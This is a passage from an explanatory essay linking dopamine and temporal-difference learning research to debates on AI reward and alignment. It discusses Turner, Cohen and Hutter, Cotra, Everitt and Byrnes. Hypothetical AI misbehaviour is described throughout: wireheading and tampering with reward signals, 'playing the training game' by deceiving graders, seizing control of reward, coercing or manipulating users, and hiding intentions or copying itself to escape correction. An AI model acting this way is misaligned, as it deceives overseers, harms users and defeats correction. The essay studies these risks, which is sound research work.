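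In the post, he also made his boldest claim about TD, that no part of the brain literally does it. He proposed that a circuit trained by supervised learning predicts only the next moment's reward, and that the brain as a whole behaves like a TD learner in many situations. He later rejected that account of the prediction error and said he couldn't remember why he had believed it, so the claim is a poor guide to his current view.

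Byrnes's newer account, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2024), is closer to textbook TD learning. Often, nothing has happened yet to show whether a thought assessor's prediction was right. The steering subsystem then adopts the assessor's latest prediction, and the earlier prediction moves towards it, as in TD learning. When something definite does happen, the steering subsystem overrides the prediction. In Byrnes's example, he goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. For thirty seconds he gets no warmth, but he keeps climbing because the assessor predicts that the plan is good. The override comes when he puts on the sweater. Because he has had the sweater in mind all along, the learning can pass from the warmth to the idea of the sweater in one step, without working back through each moment of the climb.

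The difference from textbook TD is in what the value predicts. Without discounting, the value of the current situation moves towards one of these targets:

Textbook TD: r + V(next state)

Byrnes: r if an outcome arrives, otherwise V(next state)

The textbook value is the sum of all future reward, while Byrnes's is the next outcome, however long it takes to come. If a stubbed toe produces a reward of −1 every second, the textbook value is −20 for 20 seconds of pain and −40 for 40 seconds. Byrnes's rule gives −1 for both. He prefers it partly because, five minutes after stubbing his toe, he wouldn't remember which pain had lasted longer. He thinks the brain probably doesn't follow either rule exactly.

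The two rules give the same result in a game like Go, which has a single reward at the end. They also give the same result for the light and the juice if waiting is worth 0, so the three recordings in the 1997 paper can't distinguish them. Byrnes doesn't think it matters much which is right, and he is sure the choice isn't part of the "secret sauce" of animal intelligence. So he accepts something close to the signal claim but thinks the exact algorithm matters little for AI.

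### The evidence Marblestone cites

In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone adopts Byrnes's model and adds biological evidence. He says that modern AI combines architectures, learning rules and training signals, and that researchers have largely mastered the first two. He thinks neuroscience could help most with training signals. He calls this the "sweet lesson", in answer to Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with enough computing power beat hand-crafted ones.

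Marblestone first cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who he says found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that a learner can be fairly generic, but an innate teacher needs many specialised parts. The finding fits this argument, but it would fit other theories too, because these regions also control things like breathing, hormones and reflexes, which might need many cell types even if none of them trained the cortex. He also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech on circuits that control mating. This work is good evidence for innate social drives, but it doesn't show that the same circuits send training signals to the cortex.

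The evidence from flies bears more directly on learning. Marblestone reports that the fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and that each kind signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns associations. Dopamine can therefore carry many separate signals in at least one animal. Byrnes thinks the mushroom body and the cortex descend from the same structure, but the last common ancestor of flies and people lived about 700 million years ago, so flies are weak evidence of how many dopamine signals a mammal has.

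The songbird evidence is the best of the four. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times while its brain compares the result with the memory. Marblestone says dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, and that this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Byrnes's 2021 post on dopamine quotes a description of the underlying experiments by Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area send fibres to the song circuits, and these carried the song signal. Most of those that send fibres to other movement areas carried no signal about singing.

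The songbird result is close to what Byrnes's local rewards predict, and it is hard to explain if the whole brain receives a single error signal. It also shows that dopamine can signal success at a task that involves no food or drink. Marblestone suggests that the comparison with the memorised song works like a thought assessor. This may be right, but the recordings don't show how the bird makes the comparison.

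### Is the cortex really unformed at birth?

The whole model depends on the cortex starting with no useful knowledge. Many evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, think evolution built specialised abilities into it. Some AI researchers hold a similar view and compare evolution to pretraining a network before adapting it to a new task. If they are right, genes might be able to attach reactions to some concepts directly, and we would need thought assessors to explain less.

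In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) gives several reasons to think that the cortex starts out useless. The psychologists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex has no control over the movements of a newborn's eyes, face, head and limbs, and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond. The cortex also has a similar structure throughout, even though its areas handle things as different as vision and language. One learning algorithm trained on different data would explain this. Some of the brain's wiring also seems to be random at a small scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix their inputs, and the genome could not plausibly specify all of that wiring. Anything downstream would have to learn what a random mixture meant before it could use it.

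A commenter on the series objected that this last argument fails for areas like the motor cortex, which lack the layer where such cells are found. The commenter also pointed out that some visual cortex cells respond to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyes have never opened, and doubted that any brain has time to learn everything from scratch.

Byrnes replied that learning from scratch isn't the same as being a blank slate, because evolution can still build in the learning rules, the overall wiring plan and strong biases. Image-recognition networks, for instance, often have a built-in bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels, although their weights start out random. On the visual cells, he asked whether the result holds without retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that passes across the eye before it is in use. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts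 the cortex badly.

The cortex may learn before birth from data that the body generates for that purpose. This keeps the hypothesis viable but makes it less distinctive, since a cortex that evolution trains before birth could have many of the same abilities as one with innate knowledge. The commenter came to agree that a machine probably doesn't strictly need whatever else evolution put into the cortex, which is the point that matters most for AI.

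A more general objection is that much of the model is conjecture. Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from assuming that these areas learn from scratch and then repeatedly finding elegant explanations for facts about the brain and behaviour. He considers this a demanding test because the assumption rules out many other explanations. But he proposes the explanations and judges their elegance himself, so the test should persuade other people much less than it persuades him. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

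### Reward function design

Byrnes's proposal doesn't depend on every detail of the anatomy, but it does depend on future AI being an RL agent with a learned world model. He expects this because he doesn't think language models will lead to true general intelligence. Marblestone accepts that if large enough language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety. Language models have improved a great deal since Marblestone wrote that, so this is a serious possibility.

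Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers could put in an AI's steering subsystem into three groups. The first contains drives an AI might need to become intelligent, such as curiosity or a tendency to attend to human speech. The second contains drives that are part of a typical person but apparently not necessary for intelligence, such as those behind compassion and guilt, which some very capable people seem to lack. The third contains anything else a programmer might choose, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to include the drives that intelligence requires, add some from the third group, and leave out compassion because nobody knows how to program it. He therefore thinks such an AI would be misaligned by default.

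He has therefore called for a new field of "reward function design". He says a 300-page RL textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it, and that neuroscientists interested in AI have similar priorities. Yet a tiny change to the reward function can completely alter what an agent learns. If AlphaZero received +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would become extremely good at losing. Other mistakes are harder to notice. For example, a penalty for misbehaving is really a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can only respond to what it detects.

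Byrnes wants neuroscientists to use detailed maps of the brain's wiring to work out how circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem lead people to feel compassion and follow norms. He wants AI researchers to invent new kinds of reward function, beyond familiar ones like rewards for curiosity. He doesn't claim to know which reward function would make a powerful agent care about people, or even that one exists, and says that if none does, that would be worth finding out too.

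## Two accounts of what reward does to a learner's values

Byrnes imagines a version of AlphaZero that is rewarded for losing. It would become good at losing, but that skill wouldn't show what it wanted, if it wanted anything. An ordinary AlphaZero might want to win, or it might want the +1 reward it gets for winning. Its play would look the same either way, because the two always come together. The difference would appear only if someone could offer it one without the other.

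Writers on AI safety give two accounts of how a learner would respond to such an offer. In one, reward shapes the learner to care about the things that used to lead to reward. In the other, the learner ends up pursuing reward itself. Both are versions of the values claim, and supporters of both point to humans, whose brains presumably learn from something like the TD error.

The practical difference between the two accounts is whether to expect wireheading, in which a learner manipulates the reward signal itself. A robot that cares about its score has a reason to tamper with the device that scores it and to stop anyone from repairing the device afterwards, whereas a robot that cares about clean floors has no reason to tamper.

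### Reward as a shaper

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gives the best-known argument that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal. He says he believed the opposite when he wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning.

His main example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about the nearby pizza shop, the fun evening ahead and reaching for a wallet at the counter. Because none of them was about reward, the person becomes a little more inclined to seek out pizza and friends. Someone who had been thinking "eating this will activate my reward circuitry" would have strengthened that thought instead, and after enough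 such evenings might start to pursue reward for its own sake.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to get pizza, for example, a reward optimiser would give up the pizza to get the reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally. The definition is useful because it depends on the agent's choices, which an experimenter can observe.

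In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press updates the network while it is processing trash, bins and the position of the robot's arm, so the update strengthens routines like grabbing the trash in the middle of its view. If the robot later worked out what the button does, pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it care about that. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people think of a treat.

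The mathematics of the simplest case supports him up to a point. In a policy-gradient method, the learner adjusts its policy directly, without choosing actions by their stored values. The oldest such method, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after each action by this rule:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(action | situation)

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed, and ∇log π is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. The reward appears only as a multiplier on the size of the change. The policy's input is the situation, which need not include R. So the update rule doesn't make R a goal, but it doesn't prevent R from becoming one either. If the robot had picked up the trash because it was working out how to get the button pressed, the same update would have strengthened that reasoning.

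The argument therefore needs a claim about what the learner is computing when the reward comes. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. Reward affects this kind of learner only by changing the computations that lead to its actions.
2. Early in training, those computations are about things in the world, such as trash and bins, and not about reward.
3. A learner that already cares about such things, and is clever enough to understand its own training, will see that pursuing reward would change what it cares about, and will avoid doing so.
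4. Therefore, a learner trained by reward will probably not have reward as its main goal.

The least obvious claim is that a clever learner would avoid reward. Turner reasons that a robot that wants trash in bins can foresee that pressing the reward button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor, which is a bad result by its present standards. He thinks people usually don't wirehead for the same reason. They learn to care about things like dogs, and they don't want to become people who no longer do.

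An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it ought to produce agents that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and few people make that their main goal. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training selects just as strongly for going to red things. This is a good answer to the claim that training must produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, since training also selects for policies that pursue reward.

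Turner also discusses theorems proving that certain RL algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. If those theorems described people, he says, the high reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would gradually raise the value they assign to each step toward it, until they set out to get it. But the proofs assume that the learner tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon die.

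### How well people fit the argument

Turner's essay covers less than its title suggests. In September 2023 he added a note saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO, the latter of which developers have often used to train chatbots. He had also originally called reward "not an optimization target at all", but later wrote only that reward does not automatically describe the trained system's values.

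This restriction weakens the main evidence that reward-trained learners don't pursue reward, which comes from people. People plan with a model of the world, and the dopamine finding is about learning value estimates, which REINFORCE doesn't use. So the human brain is not the kind of learner the essay covers. Turner does expect similar conclusions for model-based methods, though he thinks the setup would substantially affect which values develop.

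Turner also concedes that some people strongly value reward and that many value it weakly, and he calls this the best remaining evidence for the other side. In a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is reward, that choice defines a reward optimiser. Turner doesn't think pleasure is the same as a reward prediction error, but says he doesn't know how the two are related. Recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys cannot settle this, because they measure firing and not what the monkeys felt.

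Turner and Quintin Pope gave a fuller account of human values later in 2022, which they call shard theory. It starts from three premises about the brain:

1. The fine connections of the cortex are roughly random to begin with.
2. The brain learns a great deal by self-supervised prediction.
3. The brain also does reinforcement learning, driven by fairly crude innate reward circuits.

In Turner and Pope's example, a baby gets some juice by chance. Genes can build a sugar detector, whose signal strengthens the computations that were active just before, such as those that led the baby to reach for the pouch in front of it. Further rewards build up a group of computations that becomes active at sights like a juice pouch. Turner and Pope call this group a shard of value. As the child's model of the world improves, the shard can favour longer plans, like walking to the kitchen. These plans aim at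 juice because the computations that reward strengthened were about juice. An adult has many shards, such as those for friends, food and work, and most of them would count against a plan to spend life attached to an electrode.

The premises overlap with Byrnes's, and the doubts about whether the cortex starts out unformed apply here too. The premise about reinforcement learning depends on something like the signal claim, and on dopamine causing learning rather than merely accompanying it. But the premises could all be true of a learner that ends up pursuing reward. In the example, the baby avoids this outcome because it reaches for juice long before it has any concept of reward.

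A language model, by contrast, has read about reinforcement learning, exam technique and people who game their targets before it receives its first reward. In 2022, Turner asked why a young agent would think "putting this away will lead to reward" any more than "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue". In a 2025 note on that argument, he wrote that he had not understood that pretraining on text would make thoughts about reward possible early in RL, and that he now thinks training on human feedback may well strengthen them. He says the question is empirical.

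The revision applies directly to the premise that early computations are not about reward, but it doesn't change the update rule. The original premise remains plausible for a system trained by reward alone from the beginning.

### Reward as the target

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued for the opposite account in *AI Magazine* in 2022. Cohen and Hutter explained it for general readers in an article on The Decoder. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent, which chooses its actions to make the number as high as possible.

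The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. So far, its reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Unless the agent has strong built-in assumptions about such details, it should consider it plausible that either number determines its reward, and it can test this by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera.

Suppose the box shows 0.6, the paper says 1, and the agent thinks the two explanations are equally likely. During the test, the agent gets 0.6 if reward follows the box and 1 if it follows the camera. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it would get by leaving the camera alone. Because reward does follow the camera, the test yields 1, and the agent stops caring about the box.

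Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would next try to guarantee that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy could always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who want to remove the paper. If the agent gained enough power to beat us in a contest for energy, it would leave none for growing food.

Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose actions that maximise expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead forever, but he disputes whether training ever produces anything like it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes reinforcement learning as a program that models how its actions lead to reward and then selects actions to maximise it. The argument about the camera is persuasive for a planner built that way, but much less clearly so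 for a network that only had its weights adjusted after successful actions. That network contains no step in which it must work out where its reward comes from.

The podcast's hosts asked why nobody could just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that no one knows how to turn a string of text into a program that selects actions accordingly. That fairly described the agents he had in mind, but developers now give language-model agents their goals in text. What such an agent does with the text depends on its training, so the difficulty remains but now lies in the training.

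Cohen compares a reward-driven agent to a human addict. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile. It might glue a photograph of a smiling person over the lens and become hooked on the result, like a heroin addict but with its intelligence unimpaired. Addiction shows that reward can take over a brain that previously cared about other things. But addicts have to take the drug first, and most people who know what heroin does never try it. Addiction is only a loose parallel, because Cohen's agent would work out in advance that the photograph would bring reward.

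### Why varied training might favour reward itself

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued from how companies train their models, without assuming that they would build a planner like Cohen's. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide variety of difficult tasks, with rewards from human feedback and other measures of performance. She assumes that Magma keeps pushing for the most powerful model it can make, that this kind of training can produce transformative AI, and that Magma takes only obvious safety measures. She explores what would follow from these assumptions but doesn't predict that all of them will hold.

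Such a model would understand its own situation well. Cotra expects facts like "I am a machine learning model" to be as obvious to Alex as the fact that objects fall when dropped. It would also know about its graders, including their mistakes. Suppose graders mark 10,000 answers and have false beliefs about 200 of them. A model that always tells the truth earns 9,800 points, and one that tells graders what they believe earns 10,000. In Cotra's historical example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for keeping quiet.

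Cotra calls the higher-scoring strategy "playing the training game". The model behaves as well as its graders can tell, and knowingly departs from their intentions where that pays. Better graders or extra safety tests would raise the standard of behaviour in ordinary situations, but they would also change what the game rewards. Unless the company removed every case where deception pays, honesty could not even tie with it. Her argument, put as premises, is roughly this:

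1. Developers reward a model on many kinds of task, and what they reward sometimes differs from what they intend.
2. The policy that earns most in this training works out what will get reward in each case and does it.
3. A capable model understands enough to follow that policy, and training pushes it to do so.
4. If the model generalises well, it will go on doing this once it has real power, when the surest way to get reward is to seize control of whatever produces it.

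Training on varied tasks could strengthen a general routine for earning reward more than any task-specific one. Suppose a model trains on 50 kinds of task, with 100 rewarded attempts at each. Training would strengthen a routine specific to sonnets 100 times, but it could strengthen a routine for working out what the grader wants 5,000 times, because that routine could be active in every attempt. Turner allowed in 2022 that varied training might reinforce reward-based thinking from many directions at once, but added that it selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Both kinds of agent would score equally well, but a model with one general routine may need to learn less than a model with 50 separate ones. The figure of 5,000 also assumes that the general routine exists from the start, which pretraining makes much more likely.

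A model could play the training game without wanting reward. Cotra's human parallels include students, politicians, baristas who act more charming to get tips, and deep-cover spies, who can do excellent work for an employer whose aims they oppose. These people respond cleverly to incentives, but they usually want something that the incentive helps them get. Their behaviour supports the prediction that a capable model will notice what its graders like, but it provides little evidence about the model's final goal.

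Cotra agrees it is very plausible that Alex would end up with a mixture of strange motives rather than a desire for reward, much as evolution's selection for genetic fitness left people wanting sex, companionship and prestige. Turner uses the same comparison to argue that reward-seeking isn't the default. Cotra argues that the outcome would hardly change, since nearly any set of motives is easier to satisfy without humans in control. Even a model that wanted to help people would have had to flatter and mislead its graders to keep its score up. Its good intentions would have earned no more reward than many other goals that produced the same behaviour.

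Someone could accept Turner's conclusion about reward and still expect a takeover. Cotra's argument for danger depends on the model having ambitious long-term goals of some kind, and she assumes that Magma deliberately trains for the ability to plan towards them. The argument would not apply to a model that mostly did each task as it came, with no wider ambitions.

Cotra also describes evidence that would change her mind. Suppose researchers show that a model can recognise red, then reward it whenever it approaches a red object. If they could correctly predict that it would learn to approach purple objects instead, and make similar correct predictions in many other areas, she would have reason to think that training departs from the highest-reward policy in ways people understand. She considered experiments on the models of 2022 mostly uninformative, because those models lacked the creativity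 and self-knowledge to play the training game.

### Judging a plan before the reward arrives

Cohen's agent predicts its future reward and pursues it, while Turner's trash robot acts from habits that past reward built. An agent with a learned value function falls between them because it plans ahead but evaluates its plans by what it has already learned to value.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes human brains as "RL agents" in the relevant sense, and as the only known example of general intelligence. Byrnes's account centres on the distinction between a learned value function and an innate reward function. In his model of the brain, the value function evaluates plans. The reward function responds only after the person has carried out a plan, and corrects the value function for next time.

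His example is an addictive drug that many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted. Suppose the drug would produce a reward of 10, but the person values the plan of taking it at −2 and an evening at home at 1, and so stays at home. Because the person never receives the reward of 10, the −2 is never corrected. If the person does try the drug once, the prediction error is 10 − (−2) = 12. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of taking the drug rises to −2 + 6 = 4, so the next evening the person chooses the drug over staying at home.

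This explains why understanding a drug doesn't make people want it, as in the shaping account, and why trying it can, as in the addiction parallel. Byrnes calls the first case goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the learned values differ from the reward function in a new situation. Avoiding heroin counts as a failure from the viewpoint of an engineer who wrote the reward function, because the agent is refusing something the function scores highly. Byrnes points out that some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and some opioid addicts take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. They are in effect changing their own reward functions to match their values.

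An engineer can also build in this kind of judgement deliberately. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an agent that scores every possible future by its current reward function. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each piece of trash it collects, and could rewrite its reward function to give 1,000 points for standing still. A robot with this design would score standing still at zero, because it would collect no trash, so it would have no incentive to make the change.

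| Plan | Trash collected | Reward the robot would receive | Score under its current reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect trash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the function and stand still | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent that predicted its reward would rewrite the reward function, while one that used its current function would collect trash. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues examine more generally when tampering helps an agent achieve its goal. Hutter also worked on the camera argument, which is consistent with this research because the two concern different agents. Even if an agent uses its current function, a photograph of a smile would still get full marks if that function scores camera images.

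The distinction also affects what it would mean for an AI to learn human values. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin notes that people value things in many different ways, and considers whether human reward functions are the right thing for an AI to learn. The alcoholic on disulfiram is a difficult case for that proposal, because an AI that served his reward function would bring him a drink when his considered judgement is that he should take the pill.

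Byrnes doesn't find the gap between reward and values reassuring. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gives value to whatever reliably predicts reward, as it did to the light before the juice. If an agent gets reward when someone presses a red button on the wall, Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. He doesn't expect it to break open the wall and connect the wires, unless it has already tried that once. Turner's trash robot has no interest in its button because no value function ever attached value to it, whereas Byrnes's agent would probably value the button more than the trash.

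### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, who design reward-driven agents, criticise the usual way of rewarding chatbots, in which people rate an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that an agent trained this way can't learn a strategy its raters don't appreciate. They propose grounded rewards instead, which come from what happens in the world. For example, a rater might judge a cake recipe by reading it, while a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake.

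They acknowledge that an agent pursuing one such signal wouldn't be a general-purpose AI that follows its users' wishes, so they sketch a way of adapting the reward to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single number as the reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who asked to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish.

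The user's satisfaction would adjust this network, which could then find and correct any misalignment. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the goal at the top and grounded signals below. A little human data could then guide a great deal of learning without supervision. In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the thought experiment about an AI that covers the world with paperclips. He argued that a system that noticed people's distress would change its mixture of signals before that happened. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much more research was needed.

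Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably be an RL agent of this kind but thinks the proposal would fail. His first reason is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In one real example, an agent steering a boat in a racing game collected points by going in circles while on fire. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. One rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's approval to the reward would give the agent a reason to coerce or manipulate the user into approving.

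The two-level scheme is a more serious proposal, since it changes the reward when the user complains. Byrnes interprets it as a search through possible reward functions, each of which gives different weights to perhaps a hundred signals. He objects that if every function in the set is dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. A small example shows how this could happen:

| Plan | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep recorded |
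|---|---|---|
| Coach the user | 8,000 | 7.5 |
| Shake the tracker and drug the user | 80,000 | 10 |

The second plan scores higher for any positive weights the network gives to steps and sleep. The network might learn to give low scores to implausibly high numbers, but then the agent could shake the tracker until it showed a plausible 12,000 steps.

This leaves the user's complaint as the safeguard, which would work well for a weak agent. Someone who found the tracker in a paint shaker would complain, the reward would change, and the agent would learn. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for some time. He thinks it fails when an agent becomes good enough at planning to anticipate the correction. Such an agent would treat the complaint as an obstacle to plan around, like a cafeteria that might be closed, and would hide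 its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before the user could complain.

One possible reply is that an agent would form its values while it was still too weak to deceive anyone, and would learn that cheating fails. Byrnes thinks it would learn only that cheating fails when someone can catch it. Both sides are guessing about how an agent's early lessons would affect its behavior once it is strong. Byrnes seems too confident, since his own drug example shows that values learned early can survive an opportunity for much greater reward. But he is right that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect the early values to be good.

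Limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, would reduce its reason to gain power. Cohen has also discussed short-sighted agents as a way to avoid tampering. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years, and Byrnes agrees with them that general intelligence probably requires this.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because they are used to other people. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to respect the queue, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that make fitting in rewarding. An agent without those drives would learn the same facts but feel no such pull. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) suggests that the human drives depend partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what the person does. Few RL systems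 have rewards of this kind, but Byrnes takes the existence of kind and capable people as a sign that some suitable reward function probably exists.

Turner takes humans as evidence that reward-driven learning naturally produces values other than reward. Byrnes thinks that human kindness comes largely from particular rewards that evolution supplied, and that the same learning process with a reward for steps and sleep would produce something closer to a sociopath.

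Byrnes makes an exception for the chatbots of 2025. A model that learns to predict human text also learns to behave as people do in text, so its apparent kindness is some evidence of a kind disposition. Further RL gradually weakens that evidence. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's company intends to skip pretraining and use no human data. Its agents would begin without the human habits that Byrnes finds reassuring in chatbots. They would also begin without having read anything about reward, and Turner's original argument is most likely to hold in that case.

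## Does dopamine carry a temporal-difference error?

In their accounts of human values, Turner and Byrnes both assume that dopamine causes learning, and Byrnes also assumes that it carries a particular kind of error. The monkey recordings of the 1990s couldn't establish either point. Neuroscientists have since learned to switch dopamine cells on and off and to measure dopamine release in particular parts of the brain. Much of the resulting evidence supports the claim that dopamine carries a temporal-difference (TD) error, at least in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. But some researchers now think the signal is something other than a TD error, and others think it is an error in predicting more than reward.

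### Making the cells fire

The best-known causal test uses blocking, in which a rat learns little about a light that comes on with a sound it already associates with sugar water. If dopamine carries the error that drives learning, making dopamine cells fire when the expected sugar water arrives should create an artificial error, and the rat should learn about the light.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried this with optogenetics, which uses light from an implanted fibre to make genetically altered cells fire. They stimulated the dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar water arrived. A day later they turned on the cue light without the sound or any sugar water. While it was on, the stimulated rats spent more time with their heads in the reward port than rats without the genetic alteration,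 and more than rats given the same stimulation between trials. The difference was clear on the first of the three test trials but narrowly missed significance when averaged over all three (p = 0.055).

The researchers then tested the opposite case, an outcome worse than expected. They taught rats that a sound meant sugar water, then gave them plain water or nothing. Dopamine cells normally fall silent when the expected sugar water doesn't come, and the rats soon lose interest. When the researchers stimulated the cells at the time the sugar water was due, the rats kept coming for longer, though less eagerly than before. On some measures the difference lasted into the next day, when there was no stimulation. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports later experiments in which briefly inhibiting the cells had the effect of a negative error.

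Steinberg and colleagues tested whether stimulation simply made the sugar water more enjoyable by pairing it with one of two flavours that rats liked equally. The rats showed no preference for that flavour afterwards, so the experiments are good evidence that bursts of dopamine firing can cause learning. But the stimulation lasted one to three seconds, much longer than a natural burst, and most theories in which dopamine triggers learning would predict the same results. The experiments also manipulated dopamine only at the time of the reward, so they left open the function of the response to the cue, which is the distinctive feature of a TD error.

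### The shift that was hard to find

Many TD models make the more distinctive prediction that the error moves back gradually from the reward to the cue as the animal learns. For a long time experimenters looked for this movement and didn't find it. Some findings suggested that the responses to the reward and the cue change separately. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, a 2017 paper from Harvard, reports that in mice the response to predicted water shrank within a single session, while the response to the smell that predicted it took weeks to grow. In a simple TD model one set of values controls both responses, so they should change together.

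Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, found the shift by lengthening the delay between the smell and the water. They measured dopamine with a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. In every mouse learning such a task for the first time, the dopamine peak moved earlier, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average, or one second per 250 trials. In experienced mice learning that a formerly worthless smell now meant water, the shift was faster and appeared on the first day. The mice's licking peaked nearly a second later than the dopamine, and its timing didn't shift consistently, so body movement is unlikely to explain the dopamine shift.

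The researchers think others missed the shift partly because it is small. In their simulations, a slow sensor makes a weak signal easier to see by adding it up over time, but the delay has to be long enough for the sensor to separate the bump from the water response. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reports the shift in both the activity of dopamine cells and the release of dopamine.

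Some TD models learn without producing a gradual shift, so earlier failures to observe one hadn't refuted TD learning. Observing the shift is more informative, because a learner that corrects its estimates only after the final outcome, as AlphaGo did, doesn't produce it.

### A circuit that takes the difference

The newest support concerns how the brain might calculate the error. To calculate a TD error, some part of the brain must subtract the value of the current situation from the value of the next. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025), Campbell, Ra and colleagues from Uchida's laboratory looked for this subtraction between the striatum and the dopamine cells.

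They first replaced reward with direct stimulation of the dopamine fibres in one part of the ventral striatum, at a strength matched to a drop of water. Mice smelled an odour, and the stimulation followed on 75% of trials. Over several weeks, dopamine in the five stimulated mice began to rise at the odour and dip when the stimulation was omitted. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Striatal cells with D1 receptors also began to respond more to the odour, while those with D2 receptors did not. The D1 cells didn't respond to the dopamine itself, which one would expect of cells that store a prediction.

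The researchers then stimulated the D1 cells directly in mice that had learned nothing, using seven patterns of light pulses that switched on and off or ramped up and down. The table shows what the TD equation predicts for a steady pulse, treating the cells' activity as the value V, with one-second steps and no reward:

| | V before and after | δ if γ = 1 | δ if γ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation starts | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
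| Stimulation continues | 1, then 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Stimulation stops | 1, then 0 | −1 | −1 |

Dopamine followed the pattern in the last column. It rose when the stimulation started, settled below its resting level while the stimulation continued, and dipped when it stopped. The initial rise is surprising because D1 cells inhibit the cells they connect to. The signal probably passes through other inhibitory cells on the way. A model that took a single temporal difference predicted dopamine release well on held-out data (R² = 0.81). Adding more differences didn't improve the predictions, and a pure rate of change (γ = 1) fitted worse.

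The value of 0.53 per second is an estimate from the recordings. It is close to the 0.56 that one earlier study of waiting mice found, but another found about 0.9. If the balance of excitation and inhibition in this circuit sets γ, differences in the circuit might help explain why some animals are more impatient than others.

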